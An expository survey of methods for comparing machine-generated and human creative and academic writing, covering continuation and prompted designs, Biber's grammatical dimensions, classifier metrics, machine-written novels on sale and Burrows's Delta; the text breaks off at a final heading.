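# Genre in machine-generated and human writing: how differences in style and theme are measured

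## Genre, style and theme, and how human and machine texts are paired

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns from a very large body of existing writing. People now use these models to write sonnets, short stories, interactive fiction and whole novels, and researchers in linguistics, literary studies and computer science compare the results with human writing of the same kind. They count grammatical features, check rhymes, code plots, map which characters speak to one another, and train classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) to tell machine writing from human writing. The conclusions they can draw depend heavily on choices they make before the analysis, above all which human texts they collect, what they prompt the model to write, and which model they use.

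### Genre, register, style and theme

A genre is a kind of writing that readers recognise by its conventions of form and content. The conventions of science fiction mostly concern content, while those of the sonnet are mostly formal, with fourteen lines and usually a set metre and rhyme scheme.

*Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (Argamon, 2019) uses the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad's definition of a register as a variety of language "associated with a particular situation of use". Conversation and news reporting are two examples. People who chat face to face have little time to plan and can see what they are talking about, so they use many pronouns and contractions, while reporters pack facts into long noun phrases. On this definition, the situation defines the register, and linguistic features are typical of it because they serve a purpose in that situation.

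Style is how a text is written, and researchers measure it through grammar, word choice, rhythm or layout. Theme is what a text is about and the view it conveys of that subject. Argamon describes a similar split in text classification research between "stylistic features", such as sentence length or the frequency of function words (*the*, *of*, *and*), and "topical features", the vocabulary that goes with a subject.

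Genre is harder to distinguish from register. Argamon reports a view from Biber and colleagues that register appears in grammar and vocabulary, and genre largely in how the whole text is organised. But he also complains that many computational researchers use "genre", "register" and "text type" interchangeably, often adopting the labels of a ready-made collection. What the researchers counted is therefore a better guide to these studies than the term they chose.

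A science fiction story told as letters from an engineer on Mars to a sister on Earth has two genres: science fiction by content and epistolary fiction by form. It also has two registers, because the engineer is writing private letters, with greetings, questions, and apologies for a slow reply, while the author is writing for strangers. A count of grammatical features would probably place the story closer to personal letters than to other science fiction, while a coder who recorded only plot events would classify it as science fiction. The engineer's clipped sentences are part of the style, and the author could lengthen them without changing either genre. The theme might be the strain of long separation, which could stay the same if the story were set on a sailing ship in 1800. If a model wrote this story when asked for science fiction, a researcher who relied on grammar alone might wrongly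 conclude that the model had not written science fiction.

### How a language model produces text

The program splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a stop marker or the text reaches a length limit. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the only possible words after "the night was" are *dark*, with probability 0.8, and *quiet*, with probability 0.2. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. Lowering it to 0.5 favours the more predictable word, shifting the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06, while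 raising it to 2 shifts them to about 0.67 and 0.33.

A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. If someone types "Write a sonnet about rain", it may well continue with more homework questions, because a line like that often appears in a list of them. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, is trained further to follow requests. Post-training is all training after next-word prediction. It includes instruction tuning and learning from preferences or rewards, in which developers make highly rated answers more probable.

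In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with human writing in five registers. They left out base models because these tend not to follow instructions, which was reasonable given how they posed the task. As a result, the study cannot show whether the differences it found between the models and human writing began in next-word prediction or in post-training.

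### Adherence, resemblance and variety

Adherence is whether an individual text, such as a machine-written sonnet, follows the conventions of its genre. Resemblance is how closely the distribution of features in a set of machine sonnets matches the distribution in a set of human ones, which is how Nieth and colleagues define human-likeness. Variety is the spread of features or ideas across a set, whether or not that spread matches human writing.

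Adherence to a genre's rules, resemblance to human texts and variety can conflict. Suppose that all 100 sonnets in a machine set have fourteen lines, while 92 of 100 human sonnets do. The other eight are shorter or longer because poets sometimes bend the form (Gerard Manley Hopkins wrote both kinds). On line count, the machine set adheres better, but it is less varied and resembles the human set less because it has no irregular sonnets. A researcher could increase the resemblance by instructing the model to break the rule occasionally, but this would reduce adherence. A crude program that gave every poem a random length between eight and twenty lines would produce more variety than the human poets, but it would do worse than the model on adherence and, very likely, on resemblance.

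So saying that a model writes sonnets "better" or "worse" than people has no clear meaning until someone specifies the question. Averages can also mislead. If human stories have mean sentence lengths from eight to thirty words, centred on fifteen, and every machine story averages exactly fifteen, the two sets have the same average but quite different distributions. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *StoryScope*, where stories by five models clustered together in their narrative choices while human stories spread more widely.

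### Three designs

In a continuation design, the model continues the opening of a human text, and researchers compare its continuation with what the human author wrote next. A typical prompt would be "Continue this story in the same style for about 500 words", followed by the first 500 words of a published story. The two continuations share characters, narrator, tense and subject, so this design is a good way to hold content constant while comparing style. It also suits base models, which continue a text without instructions.

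Nieth and colleagues object that the excerpt already contains the patterns of the register, so the model only has to continue them. They think this mainly tests what the model absorbed in pretraining, rather than whether it has its own concept of the register. The objection is strong if the question is whether a model has learned what a ghost story requires, but weaker if the question is how the model's sentences differ from a particular author's when both write the same scene. Another risk is that a model that saw a famous story in training may reproduce the real continuation.

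In a prompted design, the model does not see the human text. It receives a title, premise or description, for example "Write the opening of a story, at least 400 words long, for this premise: a lighthouse keeper receives a letter dated next year." Nieth and colleagues used much the same design for creative writing. They told each model that it was taking part in an online writing forum and gave it a premise that a real forum user had posted. The human texts were stories that other users had written for such premises. The researchers cut all texts to roughly 400 tokens, so that they compared openings with openings. They took human texts only from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, to keep machine writing out of the human set. In some runs they also showed the model sample human stories, but only ones written for other premises.

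Most published fiction has no premise attached, so researchers have to create one. Russell and colleagues had one model infer a premise from each of 10,272 human stories, then had five other models write stories from those premises. This pairs human and machine stories closely at scale. But a summary tends to keep the ordinary parts of a story and lose the odd ones, so some of the machine stories' conventionality could come from the premises rather than the models that wrote them.

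An unpaired design does not match human and machine texts. A researcher might send a model the prompt "Write a sonnet" a hundred times and compare the results with an anthology. This takes little work, and it is the only design available for texts whose prompts nobody recorded, such as novels already on sale. But the two sets may differ in subject, period, length or readership as well as authorship.

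The choice of human texts can greatly change the measured gap between machine and human writing. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 200 top-selling self-published novels in which a detector had found substantial machine-written text, and measured how much of each book consisted of rare expressions that already occur in a few other books. An expression counted as rare if it had at least five words, appeared in no more than five volumes of Google Books, and was absent from a very large snapshot of the web. The average share was 41.6% for these novels, 37.2% for 200 self-published bestsellers with no detected machine text, and 19.1% for 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. The gap is therefore about four percentage points or about twenty-two, depending on the reference corpus, the collection of human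 texts that represents a genre in a comparison. The bestsellers are the fairer match because they compete for the same readers. A researcher who used only the prize-winning and nominated books would have attributed to the machine a difference that lies mostly between two kinds of human book.

### Baselines, embeddings and macro-F1

Any two samples of text differ somewhat, even when people wrote both. Researchers can judge a human-machine difference against a human-human baseline, which is the difference between two samples of human writing. Nieth and colleagues describe each text by its Biber features, 67 grammatical and lexical features that Douglas Biber counted to describe registers of English. They draw two human samples with no text in common, measure the distance between them, and repeat the draw many times to get a range. If a model's distance from the human texts is above that range,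 ordinary variation between human samples is unlikely to explain it.

Their distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. It rests on a similarity score *S* for pairs of texts, averaged over many pairs:

MMD² = *S*(human, human) + *S*(machine, machine) − 2 × *S*(human, machine)

The terms cancel and the result is close to zero when machine texts are as similar to human texts as the texts within each group are to one another. The result grows when texts are similar mainly to others in their own group.

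If 8% of all human sonnets are irregular, two human samples of 100 will differ by eight or more irregular poems about one time in twenty by chance. By this baseline, the gap between the machine and human sets of invented sonnets is at the edge of what chance produces, and a careful researcher would collect more poems before giving it much weight. A baseline also applies only to the population it was drawn from. Two samples from one writing forum may be very alike, while a second forum might differ from the first as much as the model does.

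Other studies use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. Researchers get it from a language model and need not decide in advance which features count. However, people cannot interpret the numbers, as Nieth and colleagues point out about MAUVE, an earlier embedding-based measure whose scores nonetheless track human judgements closely. Embeddings also tend to mix theme with style. Two letters from Mars may lie close together because both are letters or because both mention Mars, and researchers cannot tell which from the distance alone.

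Classifier studies often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, with a maximum of 100%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the human class, precision is the share of texts labelled human that are human, and recall is the share of human texts that are labelled human. Macro-F1 weights the classes equally, which matters when they differ in size. Russell and colleagues have five machine stories for every human one, so a classifier that labelled every story "machine" would be right in 83% of cases. Its F1 would be about 91% for the machine class and zero for the human class, giving a macro-F1 of about 45%.

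### Machine-written novels on sale

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, over suspected use of AI. Alexandra Alter's original report in The New York Times of 19 March described the case as apparently the first of its kind at a major publishing house (quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*). Ballard had published the book herself in February 2025, and Hachette's British arm brought it out that autumn. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), Hachette took the book off its website shortly after the newspaper approached it with evidence. Hachette says its imprint Orbit had decided to cancel before the article appeared (Somers, 2026, *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*). Ballard denies using AI and blames an acquaintance who worked on the text.

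Readers had raised concerns about the book's style months earlier. Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, reports that a self-described editor on Reddit pointed to an adjective before almost every noun, constant similes, descriptions in threes, and a few overused words. Human horror writers do all of these things too. Without a count from comparable human novels, nobody can say how far outside the normal range the book falls, and Wall reports no consensus on how it was written.

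Russell and colleagues slightly overstate the market-wide estimate when they write that a detector flagged nearly 20% of some 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as "largely" machine-generated. The figure comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who counted a book if the detector, Pangram, flagged more than a quarter of its passages. By that measure, 2,880 of 14,419 genre-fiction ebooks from January 2023 to March 2026 qualified, or 20.0%. With a threshold of half, which is nearer to what "largely" suggests, the share is 15.0%. None of the books disclosed whether they contained machine-written text. The flagged 20% earned 11.3% of the revenue.

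Pangram's published error rates are well under 1%, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews, cautions that detector accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. Russell and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on human style cut the detection rate for machine-written fiction from 97% to 3%, so some machine-written books may have passed as human. Chakrabarty and colleagues also left out titles with almost no sales, so the share of machine-written books among all uploaded books could be higher or lower than their estimate.

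## Grammar as a measure of style

The 67 Biber features that Nieth and colleagues count come from multidimensional analysis, a method Biber developed in the 1980s to compare kinds of human English. The method is based on the observation that grammatical features occur in groups. For example, a text with many contractions usually also has many uses of *I* and *you* and relatively few nouns. Biber turned these groups into a handful of scales, which researchers now also use to measure machine-generated texts.

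### From counts to dimensions

The scales come from *Dimensions and relations in English*, part of Biber's book *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). *Drift and the Evolution of English Style* (Biber and Finegan, 1989) summarises how he made them. He used 481 spoken and written British texts in 23 genres, including academic prose, press reports, conversation and radio broadcasts. Most of the written texts were printed in 1961, so the model describes rather older English than its publication date suggests.

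A program labels every word with its part of speech and counts features such as past-tense verbs, contractions, questions and passives that name no agent ("the task was done"). It converts nearly all the counts to rates per 1,000 words. The features are defined by mechanical rules. For example, Reinhart (2025), in *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*, defines nominalisations as nouns ending in *-tion*, *-ment*, *-ness* or *-ity*, such as *adjustment*. A program that went by endings alone would also count *station*, which would matter little in most texts but more in a story about railways. Biber's own program is not available to most researchers, as *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* notes, so they rebuild it from his published rules, and counts can differ slightly between studies.

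The researcher then standardises each rate by subtracting the feature's average across the whole corpus and dividing the result by the feature's standard deviation. A standardised value of 2 means the rate is two standard deviations above average. Without this step, nouns, which occur hundreds of times per 1,000 words, would far outweigh clause types that occur about once.

Factor analysis then looks at the correlations between all the features across all the texts and finds groups, called factors, that rise and fall together. Each feature gets a loading on each factor, a number for how closely it follows that group. The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* lists loadings on Biber's first factor of 0.90 for contractions, 0.86 for second-person pronouns and −0.80 for nouns, so texts with many contractions tend to have few nouns. Biber ignored loadings weaker than 0.35 in either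 direction.

The analysis produces factors without names, so Biber named each one by asking what purpose its features might share. A named factor is called a dimension. Contractions, questions and verbs such as *think* and *feel* all suit people talking to each other with no time to edit, so he called that end of the first factor "involved" and the other end "informational".

To score a text on a dimension, the researcher adds up its standardised values for the features with positive loadings and subtracts those for the features with negative loadings. Each feature counts only towards the dimension on which it loads most heavily. Biber's procedure uses loadings to select features but gives the selected features equal weight, so one that loads at 0.39 counts as much as one at 0.90. Nieth and colleagues describe weighting each feature by its loading instead, so their scores may not exactly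 match those of other studies.

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Some features that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved production | Informational production | Contractions, present tense, *I* and *you* |
| 2 | Narrative discourse | Non-narrative discourse | Past tense, *he* and *she*, participial clauses |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with *who* or *which*, nominalisations |
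| 4 | Overt persuasion | Neutral exposition | Infinitives, *will* and *must*, *if* clauses |
| 5 | Abstract information | Non-abstract information | Passives, linking words such as *however* |
| 6 | Elaboration while speaking | Integrated information | *That* clauses, demonstratives |

Biber found a seventh factor too, to do with academic hedging, but it rests on so few features that researchers usually leave it out.

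All the fiction genres in Biber's corpus score high on Dimension 2, but their scores vary on Dimension 1. Romance falls slightly on the involved side, while mystery, adventure and general fiction lie just below zero. Science fiction lies between −5 and −10, closer to religious writing than to romance. If a model wrote every kind of story in the same style, its writing would differ from human writing by different amounts across these genres, and a study that pooled them as "fiction" would not show this.

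### A score worked by hand

Here is an invented passage of fifty words:

> Anna locked the shop and walked down to the harbour. Her brother had waited there since noon. He said that the last boat was late. She sat beside him on the wall, watching the lights across the water, and after a while the two of them shared a bruised orange.

The Dimension 2 score combines six features, all with positive loadings. In a fifty-word text, each occurrence equals a rate of 20 per 1,000 words. The averages and standard deviations below are round numbers invented for the example, not Biber's.

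| Feature | Count | Per 1,000 words | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs (*locked, walked, said, was, sat, shared*) | 6 | 120 | 40 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Third-person pronouns (*her, he, she, him, them*) | 5 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Perfect aspect (*had waited*) | 1 | 20 | 9 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Verbs of saying (*said*) | 1 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Negation with *no* or *neither* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.0 |
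| Present participial clauses (*watching the lights*) | 1 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 9.5 |

The total is 18.9, while Biber's fiction genres average roughly 5 to 7. Half of the total comes from one participial clause. If Anna sat on the wall "and watched" the lights, the score would drop to about 9, though the story would be the same. In short texts, a single rare construction can determine the score, which is why Nieth and colleagues work with texts of at least 400 tokens. But a writer who habitually uses a rare construction will get an inflated score however long the text is, and language models often use participial clauses.

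### Participles, nominalisations and a denser style

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The researchers gathered 12,000 human texts, 2,000 each of academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blog posts, and film and television scripts. From each text they took an opening of about 500 words and the 500 or so words that followed it. They gave the models the opening and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, which could then be compared with the real continuation. They also built a parallel set from a standard corpus of American English to check that the results did not depend on one collection.

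The four instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, with GPT-4o the highest at 5.3 times. GPT-4o wrote, for example, that a boxer, "leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations as people did and 1.9 times as much phrasal coordination, which joins two words of the same kind, as in "ethical and legal". The differences were 1.38 standard deviations for participial clauses and 1.23 for nominalisations, both very large by the usual conventions. All these constructions pack more information into a sentence. But GPT-4o used passives without an agent about half as often as people did.

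The models also differed from one another. Both versions of GPT-4o joined whole clauses with *and* less often than the human writers, while every version of Llama 3 did so more often. Both GPT-4o models overused softening words such as *barely* and *nearly*, and the Llama models underused them.

Reinhart and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to sort texts into seven sources: people and the six models. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. It mistook only 4.2% of machine texts for human ones and 9.8% of human texts for machine ones. So a larger model did not write much more like a person than a smaller one. Classifiers that had to separate human texts from just one model typically reached 93% to 98%, even when the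 researchers trained them on one corpus and tested them on the other. They did much worse on academic abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, where those trained on Llama base models did no better than chance.

Reinhart and colleagues conclude that tuned models keep their dense, noun-heavy style even when the prompt is informal speech or writing. But the rates in the article pool all six text types, so the figure of 5.3 doesn't describe fiction or scripts alone. A model could use participial clauses at ten times the human rate in podcasts and at close to the human rate in novels, and still average about 5.3. On the page for the released data, Reinhart sets readers the exercise of finding the text types in which the models write most and least like people.

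The choice of stories also affects the comparison. The fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, so most of it dates from before the 1930s. Biber and Finegan scored small samples from four centuries and found that fiction's score on Dimension 3 fell from 9.6 in the eighteenth century to −1.1 between 1865 and about 1950. That drop is larger than the gap between academic prose and romance fiction in Biber's 1988 data. The same model style could therefore look too vague compared with Samuel Johnson's and too explicit compared with D. H. Lawrence's.

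If any model refused a prompt or gave a very short answer, Reinhart and colleagues dropped that text for all the models, which left 8,290 of the 12,000 texts. Some refusals concerned violent or sexually explicit passages, so the remaining fiction and scripts are probably tamer than the original set.

Nieth and colleagues provide more direct evidence about stories. They gave premises to seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families. On the forum stories, all the models except the two Qwen ones used more participial clauses and nominalisations than the human writers. All seven used longer words, and five used fewer past-tense verbs. A premise contains none of the author's prose, so the dense style cannot be just a side effect of asking models to continue someone else's text. The Qwen models were exceptions even though they are also instruction-tuned. Their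 stories also came closest to the human ones on the overall distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy, but still fell outside the range that two human samples would produce.

In all of the five registers except conversation, the models' features also generally varied less from text to text than those of human writers.

Academic prose by newer models has much the same features. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) took the academic part of Reinhart and colleagues' corpus and added continuations by GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to those by GPT-4o. It compared these with statistics students' reports from 2021 and 2022 and with published articles by statisticians. The machine texts had longer words, more present participles and more nominalisations than either human group. A classifier separated the three groups with 99.46% accuracy,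 but because most of the texts were machine-written, labelling all of them that way would have been about 84% accurate. The machine texts also continued journal articles on many subjects, while every student analysed one of four datasets, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell articles from coursework.

The students' own writing also changed. In reports from 2024 and 2025, the rate of present participles was 0.93 standard deviations higher than in 2021 and 2022, and the rate of nominalisations was 0.41 higher. Colando and colleagues cannot say which students used a model, but recent human writing is an unsafe baseline. The newest model they tested dates from October 2025. *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine writing across genres, models and sampling methods.

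### How far models shift a text

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) scored machine texts on Biber's dimensions because a list of overused features does not show whether a text as a whole has become less narrative or more abstract. They started from BE21, a collection of contemporary British English in many genres. They too used a continuation design, with the first 500 words of each text as the opening. Their corpus, AI-Brown, covers 16 models, some of them at several settings. For its Czech counterpart, AI-Koditex, they used eight dimensions that linguists had derived from Czech texts.

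Their benchmark compares a model's shift with the variation inside human texts. For each dimension,

*b* = average of (human second part − model's continuation) ÷ standard error of (human second part − human first part)

The divisor is the human-human baseline. On Dimension 1, the second parts of the human texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first parts. To get one number per model, Milička and colleagues square the values of *b* for all the dimensions, add them and take the square root.

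A drawback of the formula is that *b* depends on the size of the corpus as well as on the model, because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. If the differences between human halves have a standard deviation of 8 in a corpus of 400 texts, the standard error is 8 ÷ √400 = 0.4, and a shift of 6 points gives a *b* of 15. With 1,600 such texts, the standard error is 0.2 and the same shift gives a *b* of 30. The benchmark works well for ranking models on one corpus, but doubling *b* does not mean that readers would find the style twice as strange.

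Most models made English texts more informational (Dimension 1), more explicit (Dimension 3) and less abstract (Dimension 5). The shift on Dimension 3 was the most consistent and often very strong, while scores on Dimensions 2 and 6 hardly changed. Milička and colleagues' table lists the two poles of Dimension 3 in the opposite order from Biber's, but the direction they describe in words fits the extra nominalisations and phrasal coordination in the study by Reinhart and colleagues, since both features raise the Dimension 3 score.

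In one example, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.5 each continued a memoir about the word *hope*. Llama 3.1 kept the author's plain, slightly rueful voice, while GPT-4.5 piled up adjectives, describing hope as "brave, grounding, life-giving". This arguably intensified the heartfelt tone of the original.

GPT-3.5's style changed greatly, and about equally in all text types, when the researchers replaced a short request to continue the text with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023. With the long prompt, it resembled GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than it resembled itself with the short one. Temperature had no systematic effect, and most models produced similar profiles at 0 and at 1, with at least one exception. GPT-3.5 in completion mode, where it simply continues a text, did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at 0.

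Models did worse in Czech than in English. Several could not produce usable Czech, and some of the others differed from the human texts on all eight dimensions. The best, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall score of about 40, only slightly lower than the scores of the worst models in English. Models plausibly imitate style less well in a language with less training data, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two scores are calculated differently. The Czech score combines eight dimensions rather than six, which alone adds about 15% if the shifts are equal, and its divisor comes from a different set of human texts.

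### Base and tuned models

In both continuation studies, base models came closest to human grammar. Reinhart and colleagues found that the Llama 3 base models used most features at roughly human rates, while the tuned versions differed much more from people. A simpler classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature separately could tell the base models from people only about 75% of the time. Each base model and its tuned version share the same original training, so the difference must have arisen later or in how the two respond to a prompt. Milička and colleagues ranked the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 first in English. It shifted texts about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. The much older base model davinci-002 also did very well on Dimension 3, where most others failed.

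This is good evidence that post-training changes style, but some of the gap may have other causes. Milička and colleagues gave the base models only the human text but gave the tuned models an instruction as well, and the GPT-3.5 result shows how much an instruction can matter. The tuned Llama 3.1 also mostly reproduced the human profile well. It failed completely on some texts, which clustered at about −30 on Dimension 1, and such failures can shift an average a lot. Qwen's near-human rates of participles and nominalisations in stories also suggest that a tuned model need not write densely in every genre.

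Only one comparison separates the genres. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's completion mode with its chat mode by looking at individual texts. Nearly all the change on Dimensions 1 and 2 was in fiction (humour, general fiction, mystery and romance), while press and academic texts stayed about where they were. An average over all the genres would have shown a mild general shift and hidden the difference between genres. The Czech National Corpus' *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* lets readers look for similar patterns in other models, since each cell of its chart opens a plot with one dot per text.

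Two details weaken the GPT-3.5 result as evidence about tuning. Milička and colleagues acknowledge that the completion version had already been through some training on human preferences, so it was not a true base model. They also write that fiction became "even more skewed", which suggests that the chat version exaggerated the usual features of fiction. That would be a different fault from the drift towards informational prose that most models showed overall.

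### Whether Biber's dimensions suit machine text

Biber's dimensions are based on which features occur together in human English. If a model combines features in a way that people rarely do, its scores on those dimensions may be misleading even when every count is correct.

Dimension 2, the narrative score, is a likely case. Present participial clauses raise the score, as the passage about Anna showed, and tuned models use a great many of them. Nieth and colleagues found that in academic introductions, all their models except Apertus scored higher than human authors on narrative. Yet the same models used fewer past-tense verbs, the main ingredient of the score. The increase must come from other features, and participial clauses are the obvious candidate, since they raise the score even in a sentence that tells no story, such as "We propose a new method, achieving better results." The same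 effect might explain why Dimension 2 moved so little for Milička and colleagues, because fewer past-tense verbs and more participles could cancel out. Nobody appears to have tested this, though it would only take rescoring the texts without the participles.

GPT-4o also combines nominalisations and passives in an unusual way, using twice as many nominalisations as human writers but half as many passives. People who write "the implementation of the policy" also tend to write "the policy was implemented". In Biber's corpus, academic prose and official documents score high on both Dimension 3, which includes nominalisations, and Dimension 5, which includes passives. GPT-4o's combination corresponds to a higher score on Dimension 3 and a lower one on Dimension 5, which is what Milička and colleagues found for most models.

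The alternative is to run a new factor analysis on a corpus that includes machine texts. Dentella, Huang and colleagues did this in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), using 50 student essays, 50 Wikipedia entries and 100 texts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics in November 2023. They kept the 20 features that occurred at least five times per 1,000 words and found three dimensions, which together explained about half of the variation.

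Their first dimension resembles Biber's and measures how densely a text packs information. Human essays and human encyclopedia entries scored far apart on it, while both kinds of ChatGPT text resembled encyclopedia entries. Their third dimension is narration. It seems robust, since past tense also dominates one of the factors in *Multi-Dimensional Analysis*, a tutorial that runs a new factor analysis on an older American corpus.

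The second dimension separates ChatGPT from the human writers in both registers, with nominalisations and phrasal coordination at ChatGPT's end and adverbs and passives at the human end. Dentella and colleagues say that earlier research has not regularly found this pattern. GPT-4o shows the same odd pairing of many nominalisations with few passives, so the pattern is probably not a quirk of one model. The difference in adverbs may be, because Colando and colleagues found *more* adverbs in newer models' academic prose than in that of either human group.

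This result is less surprising than it sounds, because factor analysis is designed to find features that occur together, and when one model writes half of a corpus, the habits that set it apart will occur together in its texts. A hundred texts by a single human author with strong mannerisms might well have produced a dimension for that author. The analysis shows that ChatGPT-3.5 had a consistent grammatical profile across two kinds of expository writing, but it included no fiction. It also left out participial clauses, one of the clearest markers in the other studies, because they are too rare to pass the threshold of five per 1,000 words.

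Dentella and colleagues suggest why ChatGPT relies more on nouns than on verbs. They argue that tense, aspect and mood tie a sentence to the world and make it true or false, and that the more complex parts of grammar may reflect a way of thinking that only humans have. If a lack of human thought produced the noun-heavy style, the base versions of Llama 3 should show it too, since they have no more access to the world than the tuned versions. But the base versions use most grammatical features at close to human rates.

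## Word choice, function words and what classifiers show

Counting grammatical features requires software that labels each word with its part of speech. Counting the words themselves is simpler, and literary scholars used word counts to identify authors long before language models existed. One early success was Mosteller and Wallace's study of the *Federalist Papers*, eighteenth-century American political essays, some of disputed authorship. According to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), the study established that function words carry a stable signal of authorship that depends little on topic. Writers choose words such as *dagger* to suit the plot, but few notice how often they use function words such as *but*.

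Researchers now apply two of these older methods to machine writing. Burrows's Delta measures the distance between two texts, and weighted log-odds identifies the words that distinguish one collection from another.

### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows proposed Delta in 2002 as a way to decide who wrote a disputed text. The researcher takes the *n* most frequent words in a collection, works out each word's relative frequency in each text, and standardises it in the same way as a Biber feature, which gives the word a value *z*(A) in text A.

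Delta is then the mean, over all *n* words, of the absolute difference between the two texts' standardised values:

Delta(A, B) = sum of |*z*(A) − *z*(B)| ÷ *n*

*Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2015) leaves out the division by *n*, which makes the distances larger but does not change which texts are closest.

Here are three words and two texts, with invented frequencies per 1,000 words:

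| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Text A | Text B | *z*(A) | *z*(B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 60 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| *and* | 30 | 5 | 25 | 34 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| *but* | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 3.6, so Delta is 1.2. With raw frequencies, *the* would account for 15 of the 24.6 points of difference and *but* for only 0.6. Burrows standardised the frequencies so that rarer words could count about as much as common ones. Evert and colleagues confirmed that without this step, words outside the hundred most common have almost no effect.

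Delta has no fixed scale, because its averages and standard deviations are calculated from the collection. If a researcher adds a hundred stories that use *but* often, the distance between A and B changes even though both texts stay the same.

The number of words used also affects how well a measure groups texts by author. Evert and colleagues grouped novels in three languages, with 25 authors in each, using between 10 and 10,000 words. With the original Delta, the grouping got much worse above 5,000 words, and they concluded nobody can know the best number in advance. Cosine Delta, a variant that measures the angle between two texts' profiles, was more robust. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, later found that the author's signal lies in the pattern of deviations across the common words, not in the size of the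 deviations or in a few particular words.

### Short stories about an artificial human

*Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) applied Delta to stories that Nina Beguš gathered for an experiment on storytelling. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote 250 of the stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80, and Llama 3 70b wrote 50. People and models worked from the same two premises and had to write 150 to 500 words. In one premise, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. In the other, someone other than the creator falls in love with it.

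O'Sullivan used the 100 most common words to compute Delta for every pair of stories, then grouped the stories with a hierarchical clustering program. The program starts with each story in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until one is left. The distance between two groups is the mean of all the distances between a story in one and a story in the other, a method called average linkage. The merges form a tree, with similar stories on neighbouring branches. A second program drew a flat map on which the distances between stories match their Delta values as closely as possible.

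Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, and GPT-4's was tighter than GPT-3.5's. The models' clusters lay together, apart from the human stories, which were much more spread out. A few GPT-3.5 stories landed in or near human clusters. O'Sullivan concludes that models cannot yet write creative prose that is statistically indistinguishable in style from a human's. However, this conclusion is based on the tree and the map, and the paper reports no average distances or statistical test.

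The comparison of spread is also uneven, because each model is in effect one author, while the human stories come from many. Eighty stories by one person would probably form a tight cluster too, since Burrows designed Delta to detect that kind of consistency. The study therefore supports the claim that stories by many people vary more than stories by one model, but showing that a model is more uniform than one person would require many stories by the same writer.

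The measure probably also partly reflects theme. In 380 short stories on these premises, *human*, *artificial* and *love* are likely to be among the hundred most common words. Pronouns are likely to be among them too, and their frequency depends on whether a character narrates the story.

*Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* notes that very short texts are a known difficulty for methods that rely on word frequencies. In a 300-word story, one extra *but* adds 3.3 occurrences per 1,000 words, or 1.7 standard deviations on the figures in the table. This noise affects both human and machine stories, so it would not explain the tight machine clusters if the two groups were similar in length. But if the human stories tended to be shorter, that alone would make them spread more widely. O'Sullivan does not give lengths for each group.

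### Finding the words that differ

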